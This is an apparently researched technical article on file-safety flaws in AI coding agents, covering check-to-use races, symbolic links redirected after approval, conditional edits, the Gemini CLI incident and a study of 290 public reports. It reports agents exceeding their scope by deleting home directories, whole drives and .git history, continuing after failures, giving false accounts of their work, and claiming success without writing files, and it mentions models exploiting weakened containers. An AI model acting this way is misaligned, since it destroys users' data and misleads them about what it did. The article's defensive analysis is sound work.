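CISA's assessments list no known exploitation of either file server flaw, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53109* and *CVE-2025-53110*. They also list none for the Amazon flaw in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) or the Cursor flaw in MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549*. CISA made the Cursor assessment on the day the record appeared, so it doesn't cover later attacks. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported in July that there was still no evidence of attacks using the link flaws the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants,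 including those from Amazon and Cursor.

A lack of reports is more reassuring for write flaws than for read flaws, because an unexpected write tends to leave a changed file that somebody may find. When an agent reads a denied file through a link, the file doesn't change, and users write deny rules for the files they most want to keep private.

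## Agents that check a file in one tool call and use it in the next

In the MCP file server and in Claude Code, a program checked a path name and used it a moment later, within one tool call. A harness could fix every such flaw and still leave a much longer gap between tool calls. An agent often reads a file in one call and acts on what it read in another, after the model generates the next step.

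### Seconds instead of microseconds

The unsafe pair of `access` and `open` took about 3 microseconds on Linux in 2005. An agent's interval is far longer. Suppose Ann's agent is rewriting `notes.txt` while she has the same file open in her editor:

| Time | Agent | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads `notes.txt` | |
| 2 s | the model is composing a new version | saves a new paragraph |
| 5 s | writes the whole file | her paragraph is gone |

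In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the interval between the check and the use in agents that operate web browsers. They attribute it to the model's reasoning, which can take seconds or longer. If the harness also asks Ann to approve the write while she is at lunch, the interval lasts until she returns.

With so much time between the check and the use, ordinary activity is enough to cause errors. Jiang and colleagues describe an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads over the spot where an agent is about to click. In a project directory, the change may come from Ann, a colleague, a build process or a second agent. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyzed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that the user changed the repository in 59 percent of them. They didn't count how many of those changes fell between a read and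 a write.

Jiang and colleagues define the flaw in terms of what an action refers to. Write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the target of action *a* when the world is in state *s*, with *c* for the time of the check and *u* for the time of use. The agent is vulnerable if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

A redirected symbolic link fits this definition because the same path name now leads to another file. Ann lost her paragraph for a different reason. The path name still led to her file, but the file's contents had changed, so a file descriptor would not have helped her.

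### The first benchmark

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races in agents generally. They started from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing prompt injection, and removed the injection tasks and those that needed fewer than two tool calls. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. They labeled a task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed, and 56 of the 66 tasks met this definition.

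The labels mark opportunities for a race. Nobody attacked the agents, so the result isn't a failure rate. The tasks come from banking, Slack, travel booking and an office workspace, so they concern messages and calendars far more than files. The model was GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses. One rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

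Another defense used GPT-4o to classify every pair of tools, based on their descriptions, by whether using one after the other could create a race. A monitor then checked for the risky pairs. It detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's plans. The descriptions were not enough, because whether reading a calendar and then sending a message is risky depends on what the user asked for.

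The remaining defense, tool fusing, ran a risky pair of calls as a single operation, so the model no longer reasoned between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defenses in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 percent to 8 percent, a difference of about three tasks. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, unless it counts only what the monitor flagged, which would fit because 14 percent of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12 percent of the benchmark. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

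### Whether a shorter interval is a closed one

How much tool fusing helps depends on who changes the file. If a build process rewrites a file at random moments, once a minute on average, the chance that it does so during a 1.70-second interval is about 2.8 percent. For a 0.07-second interval, the chance is about 0.12 percent, so tool fusing substantially reduces the risk from accidental changes.

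An attacker chooses the moment deliberately. In 2005, researchers broke repeated checks with intervals much shorter than 0.07 seconds, and they found ways to lengthen those intervals.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that agents used to change database records rather than files, such as by deleting an item or granting a user a role. The tool checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step. When the experimenters forced another program to make a change between the two steps, 45.5 percent of the writes were unsafe. The tool still wrote in every trial where that change had made the action unsafe. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 percent of the writes were unsafe, so a developer who tested the tool only under ordinary load would see almost no unsafe writes.

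The browser defense that Jiang and colleagues built has the same limit. It records changes to the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The page can still change between the last check and the click, but that interval is roughly a hundred milliseconds instead of seconds.

### A link redirected after approval

In November 2026, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues tested the problem with actual files in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*. They used four open-source agent frameworks (LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw), all with the small model gpt-4o-mini. Two of their twelve experiments concern path names.

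In the path traversal test, an agent had to fetch the attachments listed in a file. Two entries were legitimate, and a third used `..` to reach a file of customer credentials outside the permitted directory. All four setups blocked the third entry. The LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen setups canonicalized the path before checking it, while the OpenClaw setup relied on a sandbox.

In the other test, the agent had to read a report through a symbolic link. When the setup validated the link, it pointed to a harmless file in the permitted directory. Before the agent read the report, the experimenters redirected the link to a private file outside that directory. All four setups followed the link and exposed the private file.

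The setups stored the approval in different places. LangChain's tool kept it in the application's state, and LangGraph kept it in the state passed between workflow steps. In AutoGen, one agent validated the path and sent a record of the validation to a second agent, which read the file. In each case the approval was attached to a path name, which pointed to a different file by the time an agent used it.

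Lazer and colleagues wrote some of these checks themselves and acknowledge that the results describe their configurations, not guarantees built into the frameworks. The OpenClaw result depends on the sandbox settings, since a sandbox that hid the private file would have blocked the read wherever the link pointed. The experiment also forced the link to change between the check and the read, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in practice. It does show that the design fails, and that a restricted `openat2` call at the time of the read would have refused the redirected link.

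*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to races between a check and a later use, one by Lilienthal and Hong and the other by Jiang and colleagues. Rashidi sees the same mistake, authorization "checked once and trusted forever", in permissions that remain in force after the task they were granted for ends and in tools that a user approves once and never reviews again.

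### Whether stronger models notice

In August 2026, Tan and colleagues tested whether nine capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, would notice that a file had changed and adapt. While an agent was fixing a bug, the test software changed a few lines of the relevant code so that they conflicted with the fix, and usually sent a message attributing the change to the user. The agent then had to continue from the altered files.

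On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. The losses varied widely:

| Model | Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
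| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Harmless edits made almost no difference, so the interruption itself did not cause the failures. In 63.3 percent of the runs that failed only after the edit, the agent had left the conflicting code in place. Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help. GPT 5.5 lost 1 point and MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 when the software changed the code silently, and both did slightly worse when they also received a message about the change.

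The two strongest models therefore coped well with short tasks. On 25 longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks. The edits were also deliberately placed where the agent was working. A model that rereads a file will often catch such a change, but even a very capable model can't catch one that arrives after its last read, so the check has to happen in the tool that performs the write.

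### Returning a handle instead of a name

One remedy is to keep the file descriptor open between tool calls. When the model requests `docs/plan.txt`, the harness performs a restricted open, keeps the descriptor, and returns a short label such as `file-k7q2`. Later read and write calls use the label, so they reach the same file. This would have defeated the redirected link in the test of the four frameworks if the setup had validated the file it opened and read from the same descriptor.

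The protection can lose the agent's edits when nobody is attacking. If Ann's editor saves `plan.txt` by renaming a new file over it, the agent's descriptor still refers to the old inode, which no longer has a name. The agent's next write succeeds, but the text is lost when the harness closes the file. Before each write, the harness should check that the name still refers to the inode it has open, and report a conflict if it doesn't.

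Handles are also lost when the harness restarts, so a resumed session has to reopen its files. And the model has to copy each label correctly. If the labels are `1`, `2` and `3`, a copying mistake selects another open file, whereas with random labels it usually matches nothing and returns an error.

### Edits that fail if the file has changed

The more common remedy lets the model keep using path names but rejects a write if the file has changed since the model last read it. Database designers call this optimistic concurrency control, which lets everyone read freely and checks for conflicts only when someone writes.

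The alternative is a lock, which keeps others out while an agent works. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor tried locks on a file that many agents used to divide their work. Agents held the locks too long, forgot to release them, or updated the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Conditional writes were simpler and more robust, though they didn't fix deeper problems such as agents avoiding difficult tasks.

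Current coding agents vary in how strictly they apply the condition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, which records the time of every read and rejects an edit if the file has changed since. The model then receives an error message with an instruction to read the file again. Checking timestamps can miss a change, because unpacking a tar archive normally restores each file's old modification time, and a file that was just replaced may appear not to have changed for years. Comparing a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents, avoids this problem.

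Claude Code uses a looser condition. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Edit tool replaces a passage of old text with new text, and the old text must appear exactly once in the file. If the file has changed since Claude read it, the edit can still go ahead as long as the old text matches, and the result includes a note that the file has other changes. This lets Ann work on one part of a file while the agent edits another. But suppose a settings file contains `timeout = 30`, and Ann changes a line above it to switch the program's time unit from seconds to milliseconds. The agent, still assuming seconds, replaces `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60`. The old text matches, so the edit succeeds, and the program times out after 60 milliseconds instead of 60 seconds.

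Claude Code's Write tool replaces a whole file without matching any old text. According to the documentation, Claude must have read the file during the conversation, but newer models may skip this for files they could read without asking permission. Ann's paragraph in `notes.txt` is therefore safer if the agent uses Edit.

The strictest rule covers every file the agent has read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system in which several agents share one directory. When an agent that has read `dates.py` tries to edit `report.py`, STORM blocks the write if another agent has since changed either file, because the edit may rely on a function that no longer works the same way.

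With Claude Sonnet 4.6, four agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5 percent of each project's tests. The average was 63.8 percent when each agent worked in its own copy of the project and merged the results afterward, and 66.4 percent for a single agent. STORM also beat separate copies with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with those models a single agent averaged slightly higher than STORM. STORM also has a manager agent and explanatory comments that agents leave for each other, so the conditional writes may not account for all of the gain.

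Even this rule can't detect every conflict. *Aegis OS* (2026), which merges the work of several agents, gives the example of one agent renaming a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. The lines don't overlap, so the text merges cleanly, but the program breaks. *Aegis OS* runs a test command on the combined result before it changes the real files.

### Choosing what to compare

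Zheng and colleagues compared strict and loose conditions on the same actions. Each trial in this part of their study forced a change into the gap before the write or, as a control, made none:

| What the tool checked | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| the relevant facts, in a separate step before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| whether anything in the database had changed | 0% | 100% |
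| whether the record's version number had changed | 0% | 80% |
| the relevant facts, as part of the write itself | 0% | 0% |

Checking the relevant facts during the write works only if the developer lists all of them. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their lists didn't cover, such as deleting an item just after another record had begun to refer to it. The fact checks missed all five, while the version check stopped three. Claude Code's matching rule carries the same risk as an incomplete list, because the old text may not include the line that matters. OpenDev's rule is closer to the version check and will interrupt the agent more often for no reason.

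The harness, rather than the model, should also keep track of the version number. In one variant, the model supplied the number it believed it had seen, and 4.9 percent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misreported the number it had been shown in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the harness kept the number, no unsafe writes occurred. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is no benefit in having them do it.

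An edit tool that follows this advice could work like this:

```python
def edit(path, old, new):
    f = open_in_project(path)          # one restricted open
    text = f.read()
    if digest(text) != last_read.get(path):
        return "The file has changed. It now reads:\n" + text
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        return "The old text must occur exactly once."
    f.overwrite(text.replace(old, new))
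```

The harness fills in `last_read` whenever the model reads a file. A short gap remains between `f.read()` and `f.overwrite()`. A database can test a condition and write in one step, but ordinary file systems have no operation that writes only if the contents are unchanged. OpenDev locks each file to keep its own writes from overlapping, but the lock doesn't stop Ann's editor from writing. The gap is short enough to make accidents rare, and an attacker who writes to the file during it can change the text that the agent overwrites but can't redirect the write to another file. A shell command such as `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, skips the check.

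The wording of the refusal also affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often the models tried again. When the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2 percent of the time. When it included the current record instead, the rate was 26.6 percent. The rate was 5.2 percent when the message explained that a required condition no longer held, and 1.6 percent when it also named the condition. These were small open models. The software would have blocked the retries too, but a clear message prevents useless attempts. STORM's refusals include the file's current text and a list of what has changed.

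### Checking and acting in one call

Sometimes the tool can check a condition as it acts, so the model doesn't need to check first. Suppose an agent lists the directory `old-build`, finds it empty, and runs `rm -r` on it a few seconds later. If a build process has since put files there, the command deletes them too. `rmdir` removes a directory only if it is empty, and the kernel checks this during the removal. Similarly, exclusive creation makes a new file only if nothing with that name already exists.

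Combining a check and the action that depends on it in one tool call does not by itself prevent the file from changing between them. The shell command `test ! -s draft.txt && rm draft.txt` deletes a file if it is empty. Even in a single tool call, the shell runs the test and the deletion separately, and another process can write to the file in between. Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools likewise removed the model's processing time between the two operations but left a gap of 0.07 seconds.

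A tool can check only conditions that a program can test. A program can test whether a directory is empty before deleting it, but "delete the drafts that are out of date" requires the model to read the drafts and judge them. Such tasks always leave a gap between the check and the deletion. The harness can at least make each deletion conditional on the draft's text being unchanged since the model read it. If someone has revised the draft, the call fails and the model has to read it again.

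## Files lost by accident: the Gemini CLI incident and 290 public reports

Conditional writes protect a file that somebody else changes while an agent is working, but they don't help when the agent is wrong about the result of its last command. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had destroyed the files in a test directory after making this kind of mistake.

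### Gupta's account

Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes Gupta as a product lead at the security company Cyware. He wasn't a developer and was trying out "vibe coding", which means programming by telling a model what one wants. He filed the case as issue 4586 in Gemini CLI's GitHub repository, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to July 21. The following sequence comes from WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and from a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces:

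1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the current directory and move its files to a folder named `anuraag_xyz project`.
2. The agent replied that it could not rename the directory it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
3. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder in the parent directory. According to Gupta the command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
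4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
5. It found the subfolders still in the old directory and tried to move them separately.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent failed to find the files and told him that it had lost his data.

Gupta's explanation is that `move` renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. The first file would have become a file named `anuraag_xyz project`. Each later file would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last.

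### Checking the explanation

Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had prepared this analysis with the help of AI. It is also uncertain whether `mkdir` failed. The agent's apology describes the failure only as something that "likely" happened.

It's also unclear which shell ran the commands. The database entry describes Gupta's log as a PowerShell conversation, but the early July 2025 version of Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* states that Gemini CLI passed commands on Windows to the older Command Prompt. The current page, *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, lists PowerShell instead.

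The documentation for these two shells doesn't support the chain of overwriting:

- **Command Prompt.** A short guide, tldr's *move*, confirms that `move` renames a file if the target is not an existing directory. But according to Microsoft, the command asks before it replaces a file, unless it runs in a batch script or a setting turns the question off. Hacker News commenters disagreed about what `move *` does if the folder is missing. One wrote that it stops with an error about moving multiple files to a single file, and another that it creates the folder. Neither result would destroy anything.
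- **PowerShell.** Microsoft's *Move-Item* explains that if the destination folder is missing, the command renames the first file to the folder's name and then reports that the name is taken. It replaces an existing file only if the user adds `-Force`.

Another commenter pointed out that a chain of renames should have left something named `anuraag_xyz project` in the parent directory, but the agent's listing showed nothing there. The public record therefore doesn't establish what happened to Gupta's files, which may be somewhere neither he nor the agent looked.

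The agent's failure to check its work is better established. Gemini CLI's shell tool returns a command's output, any error message and its exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. Google's documentation advises checking these fields. Listing the parent directory before the first move would also have shown whether the destination directory existed.

The agent may not have been able to list the destination directory with its file tools, though. It told Gupta that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project directory, but its shell commands named a destination outside it. A harness that lets an agent move files to a directory should also let the agent list that directory.

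### When a move becomes an overwrite

On Unix, the overwriting that Gupta described can easily happen if an agent moves files one at a time. Suppose Ann's agent tries to create a folder named `archive`, doesn't notice that this failed, and makes three tool calls:

```
mv a.txt archive    # no such folder: a.txt is now a file named archive
mv b.txt archive    # b.txt replaces it
mv c.txt archive    # c.txt replaces that
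```

All three commands succeed and print nothing, and the contents of `a.txt` and `b.txt` are gone. The cause is that `mv` both moves and renames. It treats its last argument as a folder if one exists and as a new file name otherwise, so the same command means different things depending on the state of the disk. Other forms of the command, all available in the standard Linux version, are less ambiguous:

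| Command | If `archive` doesn't exist | If `archive` is a file |
|---|---|---|
| `mv b.txt archive` | renames `b.txt` | replaces the file |
| `mv b.txt c.txt archive` | error | error |
| `mv b.txt archive/` | error | error |
| `mv -t archive b.txt` | error | error |
| `mv -n b.txt archive` | renames `b.txt` | leaves both files as they are |
| `mv --backup b.txt archive` | renames `b.txt` | keeps the old file under another name |

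The trailing slash and `-t` both require the destination to be a folder, so the first move fails if the folder is missing. The `-n` option stops `mv` from overwriting an existing file, but some versions report success even when they skip the move, which could mislead an agent again.

Programming libraries offer better defaults. Microsoft's .NET documentation page *File.Move Method* describes a function that raises an error if the destination exists, unless the programmer asks to overwrite it. On Linux, the `RENAME_NOREPLACE` flag of the `renameat2` system call makes the rename fail if the destination exists, and the kernel checks this as part of the rename itself. A harness could build its move tool on this call. It could also offer renaming as a separate operation, as one Hacker News commenter wished the standard commands did.

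Shell redirection can destroy a file just as quietly. Someone trying to sort a file in place might run `sort notes.txt > notes.txt`, which erases the contents because the shell empties `notes.txt` before `sort` reads it. In Bash, `set -o noclobber` prevents `>` from overwriting an existing file.

### How Zhong and colleagues studied the reports

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a broader picture of typical mistakes than a single disputed case can. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They covered 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

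The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define categories of causes and effects, and an agent then labeled all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own for those 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that lacked that information, and some rows don't add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

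| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | outside the project in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | continued as if nothing was wrong 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
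| Could the user recover? | easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

Zhong and colleagues count the last two recovery categories as unrecoverable, so the harm was permanent in 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome. But nearly a quarter of the 207 cases were demonstrations, so these percentages don't describe accidents alone.

Harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions. Agents replaced source code with placeholder text, emptied files, or replaced real data with generated data. A harness that asks for confirmation only before deletions would miss all of these. More than half of the harm occurred inside the project, so confining the agent to it would not have been enough either.

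### Mistakes by the model

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. Failures of the harness contributed to 218, and many reports had several causes. Zhong and colleagues divide the 130 cases of unintended action into three overlapping groups:

- **Wrong goal (76).** The agent did something other than what the user had asked. Some agents deleted files they were supposed to archive or rename.
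- **Wrong scope (50).** The agent understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.
- **Incorrect tool use (27).** The agent chose a suitable action but wrote the command wrongly. One tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory. In another case, malformed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

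A better file interface can't do much about a wrong goal, since an agent that decides to delete a file for the wrong reason will use any deletion tool correctly. Incorrect tool use is the smallest group, but interface designers can do the most about it.

In 56 reports the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of these it ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in the model's context (the text it works from) because the harness had shortened a long session to make room. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve the second problem. If Ann writes "always quote path names" at the start of a session, that rule may be gone by the time the agent deletes something. A tool that takes the path name as a separate argument doesn't depend on the rule.

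### Approval by the user

Many harnesses ask the user to review a risky command before running it, which should catch some of these mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with this review contributed to 105 reports.

In 80 of them, automatic approval let the harness run actions without asking. Several products have a setting for this, often called "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents make more decisions on their own, partly to save time.

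In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so the user didn't have enough information to decide. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Long commands are no easier to judge. In one test, the researchers asked Codex to replace a word in a file just outside the project. Codex wrote a shell script that checked for the file, edited it with `sed -i` and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. A user who accepted after seeing one harmless edit would also have approved future in-place edits to other files.

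More prompts would probably not help much, because frequent prompts are one reason people turn them off. It would be more useful to prompt rarely and describe what the command would do. Ann can judge "delete 4,812 files in `/home/ann`" at a glance, even if she wouldn't notice a missing quotation mark in the command that causes it.

### What public reports cannot show

Nobody knows how many agent sessions these 290 reports came from. Coding agents have millions of users, and most sessions that end normally leave no public trace. We therefore can't use the reports to estimate how likely an agent is to lose a file, or to tell whether one product is safer than another. Claude Code has three times as many reports as Gemini, but this could reflect more users, more hours of use per person or a busier issue tracker.

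People are also more likely to post about losing a drive than about restoring a file with Git in ten seconds, so the share of unrecoverable cases among all accidents is probably well below 40 percent. Quiet damage is also underreported, since the owner of an overwritten photograph may not notice for a year.

The cause given in a report can also be wrong, as Gupta's analysis shows. Users often write while upset, and many get their explanation from the agent that made the mistake. The user who posted *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* on Cursor's forum wrote that free space had fallen by about 200 GB, although deleting files should increase it.

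The reports span two years in which models improved rapidly, so the proportions may already be out of date. The reports are best read as a catalog of things that have gone wrong, which is still useful to interface designers because a command that silently overwrites files is worth replacing even if nobody knows how often agents misuse it.

### Names that the shell changes

A file's correct name can be dangerous to use in a shell command, as with a directory named `~`. If an agent passes `~/data` to a function that doesn't expand the tilde, such as Python's `os.makedirs`, the function creates a directory named `~` in the current directory. The agent later sees this directory in a listing and runs `rm -r ~` to remove it. The shell replaces the tilde with `/home/ann` before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives an ordinary request to delete Ann's home directory.

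Writing `./~` or putting the tilde in quotation marks prevents the expansion, but the model has to remember to do it. A harness can avoid the problem by not using a shell for deletions. In Python, the difference looks like this:

```python
name = "~"
subprocess.run("rm -r " + name, shell=True)   # deletes the home directory
subprocess.run(["rm", "-r", "--", name])      # deletes the entry named ~
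```

The second version passes the name to `rm` as a separate argument. No shell interprets it, so spaces, asterisks and quotation marks in the name have no special meaning. The `--` marks the end of the options, so `rm` doesn't treat a name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

PowerShell commands need more care because some of them expand wildcards themselves. In its `Move-Item` documentation, Microsoft recommends `-LiteralPath` for names like `Logs[2006]` because the ordinary `-Path` option treats square brackets as a pattern.

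Quoting is especially error-prone when one shell starts another. In the Cursor case, the agent had moved a folder and tried to remove the empty original. It put an `rmdir` command inside quotation marks for Command Prompt, with the folder's name in a second set of quotation marks inside the first. According to the user, the escaping failed and `rmdir /s /q C:\` ran instead. The user had to reinstall Windows.

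Passing arguments separately is less reliable on Windows, where a program receives all its arguments as one string and splits that string itself. A file tool that calls the operating system's deletion function directly avoids this step.

### Recursive deletion

The quoting mistake in that case did so much damage because the command included `/s`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, and `/q`, which turns off the confirmation. The agent assumed the folder was empty, so it needed neither option. Plain `rmdir` would have failed on `C:\` because it wasn't empty.

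A harness could follow the same principle by limiting its ordinary deletion tool to one file or one empty directory at a time. A separate tool for recursive deletion would list or count the contents first and ask for approval above some limit. Many PowerShell commands, including `Move-Item`, have a `-WhatIf` option that shows what a command would do without running it. The files could change between the preview and the deletion, but the preview would still reveal an error as large as targeting the wrong drive.

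By default, the standard Linux version of `rm` does not recursively delete the root directory, but it doesn't protect `/home/ann` in the same way. A recursive deletion tool built on directory-relative operations, such as those in Go's `os.Root`, would be safer because it could not reach her home directory from the project, though it could still delete everything in the project.

### Success that the agent only assumes

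Unix commands traditionally print nothing when they succeed, and neither does PowerShell's `Move-Item` by default. An agent that sees an empty result may assume that the command did what the agent intended. In the `archive` example, checking exit codes after the failed `mkdir` wouldn't have helped either, because each `mv` successfully renamed a file.

An agent can make each step depend on the success of the previous one. In a Unix shell, `mkdir archive && mv -t archive a.txt b.txt` moves the files only if `mkdir` succeeds. This wouldn't prevent every mistaken report of success, since the agent may not have run a command at all. *“Accept all” reports success without filesystem writes or real test execution*, a post about Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes an agent that announced code changes and passing tests. The user checked the disk six times and found none of the changes.

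The tool's result is a better place to solve this than the model's instructions. `Move-Item` has a `-PassThru` option that returns a description of the moved item. A harness could always return such a result, for example "moved 2 files into `/home/ann/project/archive`, which now contains 2 files". If `archive` were actually a file, the message would differ from what the agent expected. The harness could also show Ann this record directly, so she wouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

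### Deletions that take effect at once

People who delete a file on the desktop can usually get it back from the trash, but command-line deletion normally bypasses the trash. In *CRITICAL BUG*, another post about Antigravity, the agent deleted a user's personal folders through Command Prompt without sending them to the Recycle Bin. The agent then told the user to turn the computer off immediately, because Windows could now overwrite the deleted files.

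A harness can move files to the trash instead of deleting them. On many Linux desktops, the command `gio trash` does this. Using the trash protects against deletion but not overwriting, which was slightly more common in the reports.

Git covers both if the user has committed the files, and is probably why many accidents never become public. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't protect files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. They add that the agent can delete the `.git` directory, and the history with it. kingarrrt reported in *agent deletes user's .git* that Gemini CLI did this while repairing a repository.

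That user avoided a serious loss because the disk used ZFS, a file system that can keep snapshots, or read-only copies of its state at earlier times. Btrfs, a Linux file system, also has them. Snapshots include files that Git ignores, and an agent with ordinary user permissions normally can't change their contents. But they can't undo a password leak, and most people would have to move their data to a new file system to use them. Snapshots also don't separate one person's changes from another's. If Ann restored her whole project to its state before the agent started, she would lose her own edits since then. To keep them, she would have to find the damaged files and copy them back individually.

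## Staging an agent's changes: YoloFS and today's sandboxes

A system can keep the agent's edits separate from Ann's by staging them, which means holding them elsewhere until she accepts them. Zhong and colleagues designed and built YoloFS, an experimental file system that does this, after examining the guardrails in six harnesses. They presented it in 2026 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference.

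### What each guardrail checks

Suppose Ann's agent runs `make` to build her project, and a script that the build calls deletes the `docs` directory. Her harness may have three guardrails:

- A policy on file tools checks the path name that the model passes to a tool such as Read or Write. The harness doesn't consult it here, because `make` is a shell command.
- A command filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns. The text is only `make`.
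- A sandbox has the kernel check each file access while the command runs. The kernel checks the deletion but allows it, because the agent needs to be able to write in the project.

Linux sandboxes for agents mostly use Landlock or Bubblewrap. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the file tree, for itself and for every program it starts. Bubblewrap runs a command in its own mount namespace, where only chosen directories appear and some are read-only. Zhong and colleagues point out that neither adapts well during a session. A process can tighten its Landlock rules but not loosen them, while a mount namespace can gain directories but can't withdraw access to those already visible. On a Mac, the equivalent is Apple's Seatbelt.

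### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues recorded these defaults from source code and documentation:

| Harness | File tools in the project | Command filter | Sandbox on Linux | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask before writing | about 150 rules | optional, Bubblewrap | file-tool edits only |
| Codex CLI | allow | 120 rules | on, Landlock | none |
| OpenCode | allow | 10 rules | none | separate Git repository |
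| Gemini CLI | ask before writing | 75 rules | optional, Docker | separate Git repository |
| Cursor | allow | none | on, Landlock | file-tool edits only |
| VS Code Copilot | ask before writing | 122 rules | optional, Bubblewrap | file-tool edits only |

Some of the comparison's entries were out of date within months. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex now uses Bubblewrap on Linux and keeps Landlock for compatibility. It also has a beta feature that lets users set read, write and deny rules for individual paths, where the comparison had listed no such rules.

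Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a sandbox that uses Landlock and falls back to Bubblewrap. Since May 2026 the recommended default has been Auto-review, in which a small language model judges any command that can't run in the sandbox. By default, Cursor's agent can still read files outside the project without approval, but since October users have been able to require it. A separate protection stops the agent from automatically changing files outside the project.

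Claude Code's entry is still accurate. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own file tools run outside it. This separation allowed the April 2026 flaw, in which a sandboxed command created a link and a file tool followed it. Sandboxed commands can also read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a similar default Seatbelt profile, which confines writes to the project but allows broad reads and network access.

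Anthropic notes that a container or virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including its file tools. But the agent still needs access to the project, and Docker warns that if the user mounts a project directly in one of its sandboxes, no boundary separates the agent's edits from the files on the host. The sandbox itself can also have flaws. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited the weaknesses in deliberately weakened containers.

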